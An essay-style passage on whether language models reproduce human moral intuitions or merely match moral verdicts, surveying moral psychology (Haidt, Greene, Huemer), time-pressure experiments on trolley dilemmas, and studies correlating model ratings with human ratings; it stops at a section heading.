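# Can language models reproduce human moral intuitions, or only moral verdicts?

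## What a moral intuition is, and how it differs from a verdict

A moral intuition is a moral judgment that comes to mind quickly, without conscious reasoning. Psychologists study where these judgments come from, and moral philosophers use them as evidence for and against theories of right and wrong. Large language models, which are trained to predict text, can give the same answers to moral questions as people do, but this doesn't establish whether they also reproduce the quick judgments behind many human answers.

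The footbridge dilemma, which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed in a 1985 article, illustrates the difference between a moral intuition and a verdict. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander is standing on a footbridge over the track next to a large man. If the bystander pushes the man off the bridge, the trolley will kill him and stop, saving the five. Most people judge that pushing him is wrong. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* pairs this case with one in which the bystander can flip a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Most people accept flipping the switch. Both cases are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others.

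A person and a language model can each arrive at the answer "wrong" in the footbridge case in several ways, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. The person may have recoiled from the push before thinking about it, worked through an argument about using people as tools, or just remembered what a teacher once said about trolley problems. The model may have produced the word because the push and the man's death affected its output, or because many essays in its training text discuss this dilemma and reach the same answer.

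A moral verdict is the response someone gives to a moral question, such as "permissible", "wrong" or 4 on a scale of 7, however they reached it. An intuition can lead to a verdict, and so can a rule, a guess or deliberation, which is the weighing of considerations in explicit steps. People, like machines, can therefore give a verdict without having an intuition. Kauppinen (2012), in *Moral Intuition in Philosophy and Psychology*, reports an objection by the philosopher John Bengson to studies that infer people's intuitions from questionnaires. Bengson points out that a ticked box does not show that the person had an intuition in any sense that interests philosophers.

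### Judgment first, reasons afterwards

For decades, the leading moral psychologists thought moral judgments came from reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and ranked their arguments on six levels of sophistication. *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) proposed a social intuitionist model instead, in which quick intuitions cause moral judgments. In this model, people usually reason afterward, when somebody asks for a justification, and they do so more to defend their judgment than to weigh the question impartially.

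Haidt defines a moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment". It carries a feeling of good or bad, and the person is not aware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn an inference. Moral reasoning is conscious mental activity that transforms information about people in several steps to reach a judgment. Haidt counts both as kinds of cognition, so he is not contrasting emotion with thought.

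Haidt's model has six links. A person perceives an event, and an intuition produces a judgment. The person then looks for arguments to support the judgment and offers them to others, which persuades them only if it triggers new intuitions in them. Simply knowing that friends have judged the matter also pulls a person's judgment toward theirs. These four links account for most moral judgment in the model. The other two allow private thought to change a verdict. Someone may reach a conclusion through logic, or may imagine the case from another person's side, which triggers a competing intuition. Haidt expected logic to override an intuition only rarely, mostly when the intuition is weak and the person has spare mental capacity. If the intuition is strong, he suggests, the person may state the reasoned verdict while still having an intuition that contradicts it.

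Much of the support for Haidt's model comes from outside morality. For example, people who watch a few seconds of a stranger's behaviour form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer. Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. His argument about correlation is harder to dismiss. Elliot Turiel and colleagues had found that people who believe that life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and took the belief to explain the judgment. Haidt replied that the judgment could just as well have produced the belief. The reasons people give for a verdict may always be post-hoc justifications, which they produce after reaching the verdict and which may not have influenced it. Moral dumbfounding, in which people continue to condemn an act after admitting that they have no reason to, is consistent with this.

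Haidt also objected that an interviewer who challenges every answer pushes people into long verbal reasoning that they would not otherwise do, and may then conclude that moral judgment comes mainly from reasoning. The same caution applies to asking a language model for an explanation before its answer.

### Two processes that compete

The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory holds that moral judgment comes from an automatic process and a controlled one, either of which can determine the outcome. *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which are efficient but inflexible. Manual mode is explicit reasoning by rules, which takes more effort but adapts better to new problems.

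Greene applied the theory to sacrificial dilemmas. Pushing a man with one's own hands sets off a strong negative emotion, so most people give the deontological response and reject the harm, even though it would save more people. Flipping a switch arouses much less emotion, so most people give the utilitarian response and accept the harm because it saves more people. Someone can respond this way without holding any utilitarian theory. The lecture notes *Minimal Virtues in Ethical Cognition* quote a 2015 formulation in which Greene ties controlled thought to utilitarian judgments and automatic emotional responses to deontological ones.

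The pairing of quick intuition with deontological answers and slow reasoning with utilitarian ones has not held up. If it were right, people under time pressure would reject harm more often, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) accepts the psychologist Wim De Neys's argument that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still maintains, mainly because of studies of people with brain lesions, that the dilemmas engage two distinct processes with conflicting emotional and rational outputs, but he says the theory needs revision. There is also a philosophical difficulty, because the premise that saving more people is better than saving fewer itself looks like an intuition, as Kauppinen observes. A utilitarian answer can therefore be quick and rest partly on intuition.

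*The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* surveys the work of Haidt, Greene and others and describes two later changes. Researchers have given up a sharp division between cognition and emotion, and they have moved away from assuming that intuitions are largely innate. They now take more interest in moral learning, and the philosopher Peter Railton has developed an account of intuition as learned.

### How things seem

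Philosophers often use "intuition" in a different sense. Huemer (2005), in *Moral Knowledge*, begins with appearances, the mental states that people report when they say "it seems to me that". An appearance can conflict with what a person believes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines still looks longer to someone who has measured them and no longer believes that it is. For Huemer, an intuition is an intellectual appearance. A proposition seems true to someone who thinks about it, and its seeming true does not depend on inference from other beliefs.

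An example of a moral intuition is that it seems unjust to punish a person for a crime he did not commit. The claim that the United States should not have invaded Iraq in 2003 is not an intuition, even for those who find it obvious, because its appeal rests on other beliefs about deaths and weapons. Huemer's best evidence that intuitions differ from beliefs is a case in which a doctor could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Some philosophers believe that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. This implies that the doctor should kill the patient, but they admit that doing so still seems wrong.

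Others deny that intuitions are a special kind of mental state. David Lewis wrote that "our 'intuitions' are simply opinions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses the term for moral beliefs that are strong, stable and immediate. In *Moral Intuition*, Bedke objects that a person can believe something without finding it intuitive, as he believes he was born on 18 March, and can have an intuition while disbelieving its content. Both observations seem right, and Lewis's view can accommodate them only by saying that when a claim still seems true to someone who disbelieves it, that seeming is not an intuition.

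The disagreement over speed matters more for experiments. Kauppinen explains that an intuition in the philosophers' sense is immediate because its justification does not depend on some other justified belief. Reaching one can still take time and effort, as appreciating a work of art does. John Rawls went further and based his method in ethics on considered judgments, which exclude unreflective gut reactions. Psychologists' definitions include much that philosophers would leave out, such as the hunches and impulses Bedke mentions, in which no proposition seems true. This section opened with the psychologists' definition, a quick judgment made without conscious steps. Timed experiments can test whether a judgment fits that definition, but they cannot show by themselves that anything seemed true to the person making it.

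### The marks of an intuition

These accounts suggest five marks by which an observer might recognise an intuition, though they do not agree on which ones are essential.

Haidt, Greene and Huemer all require that an intuition come without deliberation in some sense. Haidt rules out any awareness of intermediate steps, and Greene's automatic settings work without explicit reasoning. Huemer excludes only inference. Someone who thinks about the footbridge case for ten minutes until it becomes clear to them that the push is wrong has an intuition by Huemer's standard, but probably not by Haidt's.

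Intuitions also vary in strength, which a one-word verdict does not show. If the side track in the switch case holds only a pile of sand, everybody agrees that the bystander should divert the trolley, and Huemer takes this to be a clearer intuition than the one about sacrificing one person for five. Strength matters in his account because people keep the stronger of two conflicting appearances, and in Haidt's because it affects whether reasoning can prevail over an intuition. Sinnott-Armstrong's definition excludes faint leanings.

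Another mark of a moral intuition is sensitivity to the details of a case. Bedke describes a doctor with a single dose of a drug, who can give all of it to one patient or a fifth of it to each of five others. Most people allow the doctor to save the five, but most forbid the organ transplant, although the numbers are the same. Something besides the number of lives affects their judgment, and they often have trouble saying what it is. Greene's theory needs this mark because he built it to explain why people respond differently to the footbridge and switch cases. Huemer does not require it of every intuition, since "enjoyment is better than suffering" is intuitive but has no details to vary. People can also be swayed by irrelevant details. In an experiment by Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill that Bedke recounts, people on average slightly opposed throwing a switch when it was described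 in terms of a death, and slightly favoured it when it was described in terms of saving five.

An intuition may persist in two senses when reasons fail. For Haidt, a person keeps condemning an act after every argument for condemning it has failed. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) cites several studies in which people could not give a rational basis for convictions they held strongly. For Huemer, the appearance persists after the person has come to believe the opposite, as the two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Lewis's account does not allow this second kind of persistence, because it treats the intuition as an opinion, which the person no longer holds.

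The most disputed feature of moral intuitions is feeling. Haidt includes it in his definition, and Greene's automatic responses are emotional. Kauppinen identifies moral intuitions with emotions of a certain kind. He argues that what seems wrong often feels wrong even to a person who believes it is right, and that the feeling can move people to act. Huckleberry Finn, for example, lies to the slave-catchers because it feels right, despite everything he has been taught. Huemer treats intuitions as intellectual appearances, which require no feeling. Bedke allows for both kinds. Sentiment is unlikely to explain why people accept that "better than" is transitive, meaning that whatever is better than B is also better than anything worse than B. It is more likely to explain the judgment that rape is impermissible.

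### How a language model arrives at an answer

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token that did come next more probable. Formally, it reduces the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). The text includes advice columns, court judgments, novels and philosophy papers about trolley problems, so a model that predicts it well must pick up a great deal about what people condemn and how they argue. At this stage the model continues documents, so given the footbridge case, it might produce an answer or another exam question.

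Preference training comes afterwards. People, or a second model that applies written rules, compare or score candidate answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make approved answers more probable. This can make a model more helpful and more cautious, but it can also change its moral verdicts. The graders see what the model writes but not the computation behind it, so they can reward a verdict without knowing how the model reached it. Developers of many recent models also reward written reasoning that ends in a correct answer, on problems where software can check it.

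The finished model produces an answer one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token from the question and any text already written, then the program selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In instant mode, the model writes little or no reasoning beforehand, and its verdict may be the first word. In thinking mode, the same model writes out reasoning first, sometimes at great length, and all of that text can influence the verdict. If a model answers "wrong" and then explains why, the written explanation cannot have helped to produce the verdict, because it came afterwards.

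An instant answer is a first-pass judgment, one that a person or a model gives before deliberating. Like a human intuition, it has no explicit steps, but the likeness may end there. A model passes the question through many layers of computation before it produces a word, and we can't tell from the absence of written reasoning whether those layers do something comparable to weighing considerations. Haidt's definition also refers to what appears in consciousness, and we can't assume that a model is conscious.

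### What "reproduce" can mean

People who say that a model reproduces human moral intuitions may mean only that it gives the same verdicts as humans. To test this, researchers give people and the model the same cases and compare their answers. The test helps predict what a model will tell its users, but a list of stored answers could pass it.

A stronger claim is that the model's verdicts respond to the same details as people's do. Greene attributes much of people's resistance in the footbridge case to the use of personal force, so they should object less if the bystander throws a switch that drops the large man through a trapdoor instead of pushing him. If a model's verdicts shift as people's do over many such changes and in unfamiliar stories, it is doing more than recalling a famous example. But it might still be predicting people's verdicts, as an anthropologist might predict those of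 a community whose morals she does not share.

The strongest claim is that the model reaches its verdicts by a process, or in a state, similar to people's. Establishing this requires evidence about what happens before the answer, because no number of matching answers is enough. Accounts of intuition disagree about what that evidence would have to show. On Haidt's account, a judgment must arrive with a feeling and without conscious steps. On Greene's, an automatic response must be able to conflict with a controlled one. Huemer would look for a state in which an act seems wrong, and continues to seem wrong even after the thinker concludes that it is right. If Kauppinen is correct, a system without emotions has no moral intuitions, even if it agrees with people on every case. On Huemer's account, a lack of feeling would not be enough to rule out moral intuitions.

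## How people judge when they have little time

To tell whether a language model reaches moral verdicts as people do, we need to know how people reach them. Psychologists can't observe intuitions directly, so they interfere with deliberation and check whether the verdicts change. Most use sacrificial dilemmas, for which Greene's dual-process theory predicts that people in a hurry will accept harm less often than people who take their time.

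### Ways to hurry a judgment or slow it down

The simplest method is to give participants only a few seconds to answer after they read a case. A verdict given that quickly probably didn't come from long deliberation, so it is a good candidate for an intuition, but it could also be a guess. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, warns that time pressure may often reduce how well people understand a case instead of how much they reason about it.

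Other experimenters make people wait a set time before answering. This gives people time to deliberate, but some may decide at once and then wait. Experimenters can also tell people to answer intuitively or to think carefully, though participants may then work out which answer the experimenter expects.

A memory task is meant to hinder deliberation without limiting time. Participants memorise a string of digits or a complicated pattern of dots on a grid and have to remember it while they judge the case. Deliberation uses working memory, the limited store for information in current use, while automatic processes supposedly need little of it. If the task was hard enough and people's verdicts don't change under this cognitive load, they probably didn't need much deliberation to reach them. However, 51 of the 109 results that Rehren collected came from studies with no reported test of whether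 the manipulation worked.

All these methods usually compare two groups, so they measure an average shift but don't identify who changed their mind. In the two-response design, the same person answers the same case twice, first in a hurry and then with no time pressure. The first answer is a first-pass judgment, and the second shows whether deliberation altered it. One weakness is that people who have just committed to an answer may repeat it to stay consistent.

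### Deadlines with opposite effects

In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) reported what they believed to be the first demonstration that limiting people's time changes their moral judgments. They gave ten dilemmas to 67 psychology students in Basel and asked whether the proposed action was morally right. The students read each case for just under half a minute on average before moving on to the question. One group then had at most eight seconds to answer, with a countdown on the screen, and took less than three on average. The other group had to wait three minutes before answering.

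The deadline made a difference in three of the ten dilemmas. In these, someone has to lay hands on an innocent person, whose death is the means of saving the others. The hurried students gave the deontological response 52% of the time and the delayed students 31%. In the two dilemmas where the death is a side effect, the figures were 21% and 26%, and in the five with no such personal violence they were 42% and 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Suter and Hertwig then repeated the experiment with 80 students and no time limits, telling half of them to answer quickly and intuitively and the rest to deliberate as long as they liked. In the same three dilemmas, the first group gave the deontological response 50% of the time and the second group 32%.

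Greene's theory predicts this result, since hurrying mattered only where he expects a strong emotional reaction. But the evidence comes from only three dilemmas and a few dozen students per group, and a rise from about 30% to about 50% could also occur if some hurried people were guessing. In another condition, Suter and Hertwig distracted 34 participants for three minutes and then asked for their intuitive judgments. These participants gave the deontological response 31% of the time, just like those who had deliberated for three minutes. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought can also control the first gut reaction. If so, a utilitarian answer does not require conscious reasoning, even in the cases that fit Greene's theory best.

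Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran a much larger test with 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In the timing experiment, 1,102 people judged four dilemmas, either within 35 seconds or after a compulsory 35-second wait. The hurried group gave the utilitarian response 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Men and women differed more, at 53% and 44%. The other 311 participants, all students in Sweden, took part in a cognitive-load experiment. Some first watched a video that demanded close attention, and others also held seven-digit numbers in memory as they answered. Load had no significant overall effect either.

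Whether the hurried group approved more or less often than the delayed group depended on the dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, 25% of the hurried group approved of pushing the man, compared with 15% of the delayed group, which is the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. The hurried group also approved of flipping the switch more often (66% against 59%). Guessing would pull answers toward an even split, so it could explain the footbridge result but not the switch result. In a lifeboat dilemma, the hurried group approved less often (46% against 51%), but this difference was significant only when the researchers controlled for age, gender and country.

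A defender of the theory can reply that Tinghög and colleagues' 35-second limit was too long. It seems to have covered both reading and answering, whereas Suter and Hertwig's eight seconds began after participants had finished reading. Tinghög and colleagues' evidence that time pressure worked came from a separate session, which used a puzzle about jellybeans with a seven-second limit. Their null result is therefore weaker evidence about first-pass judgments than their sample size suggests.

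But tighter limits have not supported the prediction. In *Extreme time-pressure reveals utilitarian intuitions in sacrificial dilemmas*, Alejandro Rosas and David Aguilar-Pardo (2020) found the reverse of Suter and Hertwig's result. People with less time gave more utilitarian responses, according to the lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*. Rehren lists the paper's four online studies, which had between 344 and 709 participants each. All the dilemmas were personal, like the footbridge. One group had a deadline and was told to think fast, while the other had to wait before answering and was told to consider the case carefully.

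### Asking the same person twice

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) used the two-response design to test whether people reach utilitarian answers by correcting a deontological first impulse. Participants answered first under a deadline and a memory load, then again with neither. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) summarise the results in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. People gave the utilitarian response both times in about 74% of cases and the deontological response both times in about 10%. They switched from deontological to utilitarian, as the correction account requires, in about 11%. Of the final answers that were utilitarian, 87.5% had been utilitarian from the start.

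Most of these people evidently did not need to deliberate to find the sacrifice acceptable. The same figures partly support Greene, though. They leave only about 5% of cases for switches away from the utilitarian response, so people who changed their minds moved toward it roughly twice as often. About half of those who began with a deontological answer abandoned it. Deliberation seems to have moved some people toward saving more lives, but it accounts for a small part of the utilitarian responses.

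Even with this design, results vary between experiments. Vega and colleagues (2021) asked people for the first answer that came to mind and, in parts of the research, for a considered answer as well. According to the lecture notes, faster responses tended to be deontological in their first study and utilitarian in their second, even though the second was partly meant to replicate the first. Rehren's list shows that all the dilemmas in the first study were personal but only half of those in the second were, which may matter.

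### Memory load and the reluctance to act

Greene and colleagues expected cognitive load to interfere specifically with utilitarian judgment. In their 2008 experiment, 82 students judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits beneath the text and pressing a key whenever they saw a 5. Load slowed their utilitarian responses by about 0.75 seconds but did not make those responses less frequent or change the speed of deontological ones. Greene took this as support for his theory. Some later researchers found fewer utilitarian responses under load, and others found no change. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) describes the matter as still under debate.

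Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon (2014) varied the number of people whom one death would save. As Quinlan and Cohen recount, cognitive load reduced approval of the sacrifice when it saved five people, but not when it saved 500. Trémolière and Bonnefon concluded that a large enough benefit makes the utilitarian answer easy. Critics noted that, in the same data, the number of lives made a difference only to participants under heavy load, which would be odd if taking account of the numbers required spare mental capacity.

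Ordinary dilemmas also can't distinguish a strong aversion to harm from a lack of concern for saving more people, since either can lead someone to reject the sacrifice. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski (2013) separated the two with process dissociation, a method that adds cases where the harm isn't worth it. In an example from *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020), experiments on animals might lead to a life-saving drug in one version and to a cosmetic for smooth skin in the other. In the cosmetic version, concern for consequences and aversion to harm both count against the experiments.

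Let *U* be the probability that concern for consequences settles the answer, and *D* the probability that aversion to harm settles it when concern for consequences does not. The method then assumes that

P(reject | drug version) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

P(reject | cosmetic version) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *U*, and dividing the first by 1 − *U* gives *D*. Someone who rejects harm in 60% of cases of the first kind and 90% of the second has a *U* of 0.30 and a *D* of about 0.86. Conway and Gawronski found that memorising a string of digits lowered *U*, as Greene's theory predicts.

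Gawronski and other colleagues later saw a flaw in this. In the standard dilemmas, accepting the harm always means doing something, so a person who prefers to do nothing when distracted will look less utilitarian. In 2017 they added a third quantity for this preference and ran two load studies with 194 people each. They concluded, as quoted in the lecture notes, that load strengthened the preference for inaction and didn't affect people's sensitivity to consequences. According to the notes, that explanation is also hard to reconcile with Bago and De Neys's findings, because a preference for inaction should have made their hurried participants look less utilitarian.

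### The average over 68 studies

Rehren combined the published experiments on deadlines, delays, memory load, mental fatigue and instructions to reflect or answer intuitively, a total of 68 studies with 14,003 participants. He expressed each result as *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted it as positive if it was in the direction Greene predicted. The average effect was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 and a *p*-value of 0.057. An effect of this size would move the share of utilitarian responses by about three percentage points in a dilemma that splits people evenly.

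Even that average may be too high, because there were fewer small studies with results against the theory than expected, which suggests that some were never published. One standard correction for the missing studies lowered the average to −0.02, and another lowered it to −0.11, although Rehren cautions that the second method tends to correct too much. Greene had recommended testing his theory only on personal dilemmas that divide people. Among studies that did so, the average was 0.05, still not distinguishable from zero.

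Some of Rehren's results fit the theory better. In studies where a check confirmed that the manipulation had worked, the average effect was 0.11 and statistically significant. However, it did not differ reliably from the average in the other studies, and studies that combined several manipulations, which should be the most powerful, averaged −0.09. Rehren also acknowledges that many of the experiments were small and few were registered in advance. His finding is good evidence against a large general effect of hurry on sacrificial judgments, but weak evidence that hurry never matters, because the results varied a great deal even within single studies and an average can hide opposite effects in different dilemmas.

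### Slow answers and difficult choices

Some early support for Greene's theory came from how long people took to answer without time pressure. In his first brain-imaging study, in 2001, participants took especially long when they approved of personal harm. Greene thought they first had to overcome an emotional reaction. Quinlan and Cohen describe a later reanalysis, which traced the pattern to a few dilemmas where almost everybody disapproved. Once the researchers removed these, approving no longer took unusually long.

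Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay offer a rival explanation, in which response time depends on how evenly the two options are matched for the person choosing. Each dilemma has a level of difficulty, which is high if the sacrifice achieves little or does great harm. Each person has a level of readiness to break a moral rule for the greater good. If readiness far exceeds difficulty, the person approves quickly, and if difficulty far exceeds readiness, the person disapproves quickly. People are slow when the two are close, whichever answer they eventually give. On this account, people can consider both the moral rule and the greater good from the start, without having to consider one before the other.

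The two explanations make different predictions about dilemmas that divide people evenly. If utilitarian answers come from a slower process, they should still take longer. If response time reflects conflict, both answers should take equally long. Tinghög and colleagues report that Baron and his co-authors found no difference in response time in such cases, and that Baron and Gürçay's meta-analysis of 26 experiments found that response time did not reliably predict which answer people gave.

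*Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* (Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo, 2019) tested the conflict account with sacrifices that ranged from unattractive to attractive. In the least attractive, killing one innocent person saved five. In others, the victim was threatening five people with a grenade, or would die anyway and the sacrifice would save 100,000. Three samples of 100, 80 and 284 people rated each act from "totally wrong" to "totally right" and said how much conflict they felt. People who chose either end of the scale reported less conflict than those who chose the middle.

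In the sample of 80, utilitarian answers were neither faster nor slower than other answers when all cases were combined. But people who leaned toward approval took longer in the least attractive case, where approval was unpopular, and less time in the grenade case, where it was popular. This is hard to explain if one type of moral judgment is inherently faster than another. The conflict account didn't fit perfectly either, because some people who chose "totally right" took a long time without reporting more conflict, and the correlation between reported conflict and response time was only 0.28. Response time probably reflects several things, including how long someone needs to understand the question.

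Baron and Gürçay's account also makes it risky to infer from a quick answer that a person relied on intuition. A person may answer quickly because a strong reaction came to mind, or because a moment's thought showed one option to be far better.

### People who are inclined to reason

Reasoning may still favour utilitarian answers in a way that a few seconds' delay doesn't capture. Across eight studies with 4,204 participants, Patil and colleagues compared people who reason more, or reason better, with people who do so less. They measured reasoning with questionnaires about thinking style, puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong, and learning tasks that reward planning. People who scored higher on reasoning tended to prefer utilitarian solutions, but they showed no less concern about harm, so being less upset by harm doesn't seem to explain their preference.

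The association was clearer with some methods than with others. Patil and colleagues used ordinary dilemmas with their first two samples, of 1,127 and 109 people, and got an inconclusive result. Among 50 people who had brain scans, those who gave more utilitarian responses had a thicker cortex in a region involved in planning and deliberate control. The remaining studies used process dissociation.

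These findings concern differences between people, while the timed experiments concern what happens within a single judgment, so both can be right. Someone who has often thought about trade-offs between lives may come to find the utilitarian answer immediately obvious. Their earlier reasoning would then shape their answer even under a deadline.

Reflection doesn't always lead in that direction. McPhetres and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Reflecting on God's Will* that reflection contributes to religious people's deontological responses. Their three studies, all on Rehren's list, had 220, 186 and 801 participants. The first used a deadline and the other two used a memory task. If people hold a prohibition on killing as a considered commitment, thinking more can make them refuse more firmly.

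### Using the human pattern to test a model

Experiments on people show that researchers can't classify a model's verdicts by content, counting refusals to push the man as intuition and approvals as reasoning. Most of Bago and De Neys's participants gave utilitarian answers at once, and people can arrive at a deontological answer by thinking. Quinlan and Cohen trace the mistake to the habit of naming a response after the process that supposedly caused it. They point out that if half of a group approves of a sacrifice and half disapproves, the result could come from two kinds of reasoning, from one kind that often goes wrong, or from people choosing at random. Process dissociation has the same problem, since it assumes that whichever process takes effect always produces its own answer without error.

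If a model rejects the push in instant mode but accepts it in thinking mode, the change shows that the written reasoning made a difference, but not that the first answer resembled a human intuition. A model's instant answers can also be utilitarian and still resemble people's first-pass judgments.

A fair comparison would give people and the model the same dilemmas, and collect both hurried and unhurried answers from the people. Researchers could then test whether the model's first answers are closer to the hurried ones, and whether reasoning shifts its answers in the same direction and by a similar amount as extra time shifts people's. They would need to compare each dilemma separately, because hurried people in the study by Tinghög and colleagues were more willing to push the man off the footbridge but, if anything, less willing to throw someone out of the lifeboat. A model that became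 more utilitarian on every dilemma when it reasoned would fit the older version of dual-process theory better than it fits most of the people in these experiments.

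## How closely model answers match human moral ratings

Most tests of a model's moral judgment compare its answers with those of people who had no time limit. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing tests focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgments of carefully chosen cases. Because the people had time to deliberate, these tests compare verdicts, and some of the human verdicts may come more from deliberation than from intuition. The tests can still show whether a model agrees with people, and on which cases.

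### A correlation of 0.95

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to rate 464 moral scenarios that people had already rated in psychology studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.95. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that the match held for men and women and for people of different ages.

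Dillion and colleagues suggested that a model could stand in for human participants in some structured tasks, such as trying out scenarios before an experiment. They also warned that it averages over differences between people and is insensitive to culture. Another reason for caution is that psychologists had published these scenarios, so GPT-3.5's training text may have included them or others very like them.

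### When one word changes the case

To test whether the match held for unfamiliar cases, Schröder and colleagues wrote a second version of 30 of the scenarios, using nearly the same words but changing the meaning. In one, they changed the reason a person cut off an elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him". They recruited 400 Americans online and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

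Four models received the same instructions as the human participants, including a warning that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that the surprising words were not errors. They also received a few rated examples, as in the 2023 study. One model was Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 further trained on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

| Model | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in the model's rating |
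|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

All four models matched people almost perfectly on the original scenarios, but much less well on the reworded ones. People's average ratings changed by 2.20 points, nearly twice as much as the most responsive model's. Centaur's extra training on human responses made no visible difference.

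People gave an average rating of 2.6 to working on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, but −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.86 and 3.81. People rated setting traps to kill stray cats at −2.78 and setting traps to kill rats at 1.24. GPT-4o-mini's rating also rose, from −3.96 to −1.59, but stayed negative.

GPT-4o-mini predicted people's ratings of the reworded scenarios no better than other people's ratings of the original scenarios did. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings of the reworded scenarios, and the ratings of the originals had a correlation of 0.54.

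Some of the fall in correlation is due to the scenarios themselves. People's average ratings of the original scenarios were all far from zero, with 16 between 2.4 and 3.4 and 14 between −3.5 and −1.9. A rater who gave one score to every good act and another to every bad act would also have reached a correlation of 0.99. Nine of the reworded scenarios had averages within half a point of zero, and rating cases like these well requires finer distinctions. A few of the reworded scenarios were also very odd. People gave 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, which suggests that some of them misread it too.

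None of this explains the prisoners example, where the meaning clearly changed and people's ratings changed by almost four points. Schröder and colleagues attribute such failures to models generalising from similar wording rather than similar meaning. The four models are old by 2026 standards, though, and current ones may well do better on the same sentences.

### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation reflects whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, but not their level or their spread. Let *h* be people's average rating of a case and *m* the model's rating. If

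*m* = *a* + *b* × *h*

for every case, the correlation is exactly 1, whatever the value of *a* and for any positive *b*. Suppose people rate three acts −1, 0 and 1, and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4. The correlation is perfect, although the model has given a mild lapse the worst score on the scale.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' predictions for 60 situations with average ratings from 940 people. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were high, but model and human ratings clearly differed in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Comparing these counts is a little unfair, because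 an average over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere on the scale, while a single answer tends to be a round number.

Models show the same tendency to extremes in experimental effects as in single ratings. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. One concerned people's tendency to see an act as more of a cause of an outcome if the act breaks a moral norm. The models matched people better in some experiments than in others, and GPT-4 came closest overall. Even where the correlation was high, the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because the models' answers varied less than people's.

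Less variation can inflate an effect when researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, as Rehren did. If people rate two versions of a story one point apart, with a standard deviation of 2, the effect is 0.5. If a model also rates them one point apart but with a standard deviation of 0.25, the effect is 4. The standard deviations in the rewording experiment were similar to these. They were between 1 and 3 for people's ratings of every scenario, and usually below 0.5 for GPT-4o-mini's.

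Park and colleagues, whom Almeida and colleagues cite, found that an earlier OpenAI model answered some questions about politics and moral philosophy almost as uniformly as people would answer 2 + 2. They called this extreme uniformity the "correct answer" effect. How much a model's answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how often it selects less probable tokens. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature above the default to get a wider range of answers.

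Low variation in a model's answers is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace a sample of people with the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model fails to reproduce human intuitions. Human ratings vary mostly because people disagree with each other. Running one model many times is more like asking one person the same question repeatedly, and someone with a firm intuition that pushing the man is wrong would also give the same answer every time.

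### Who gets the kidney

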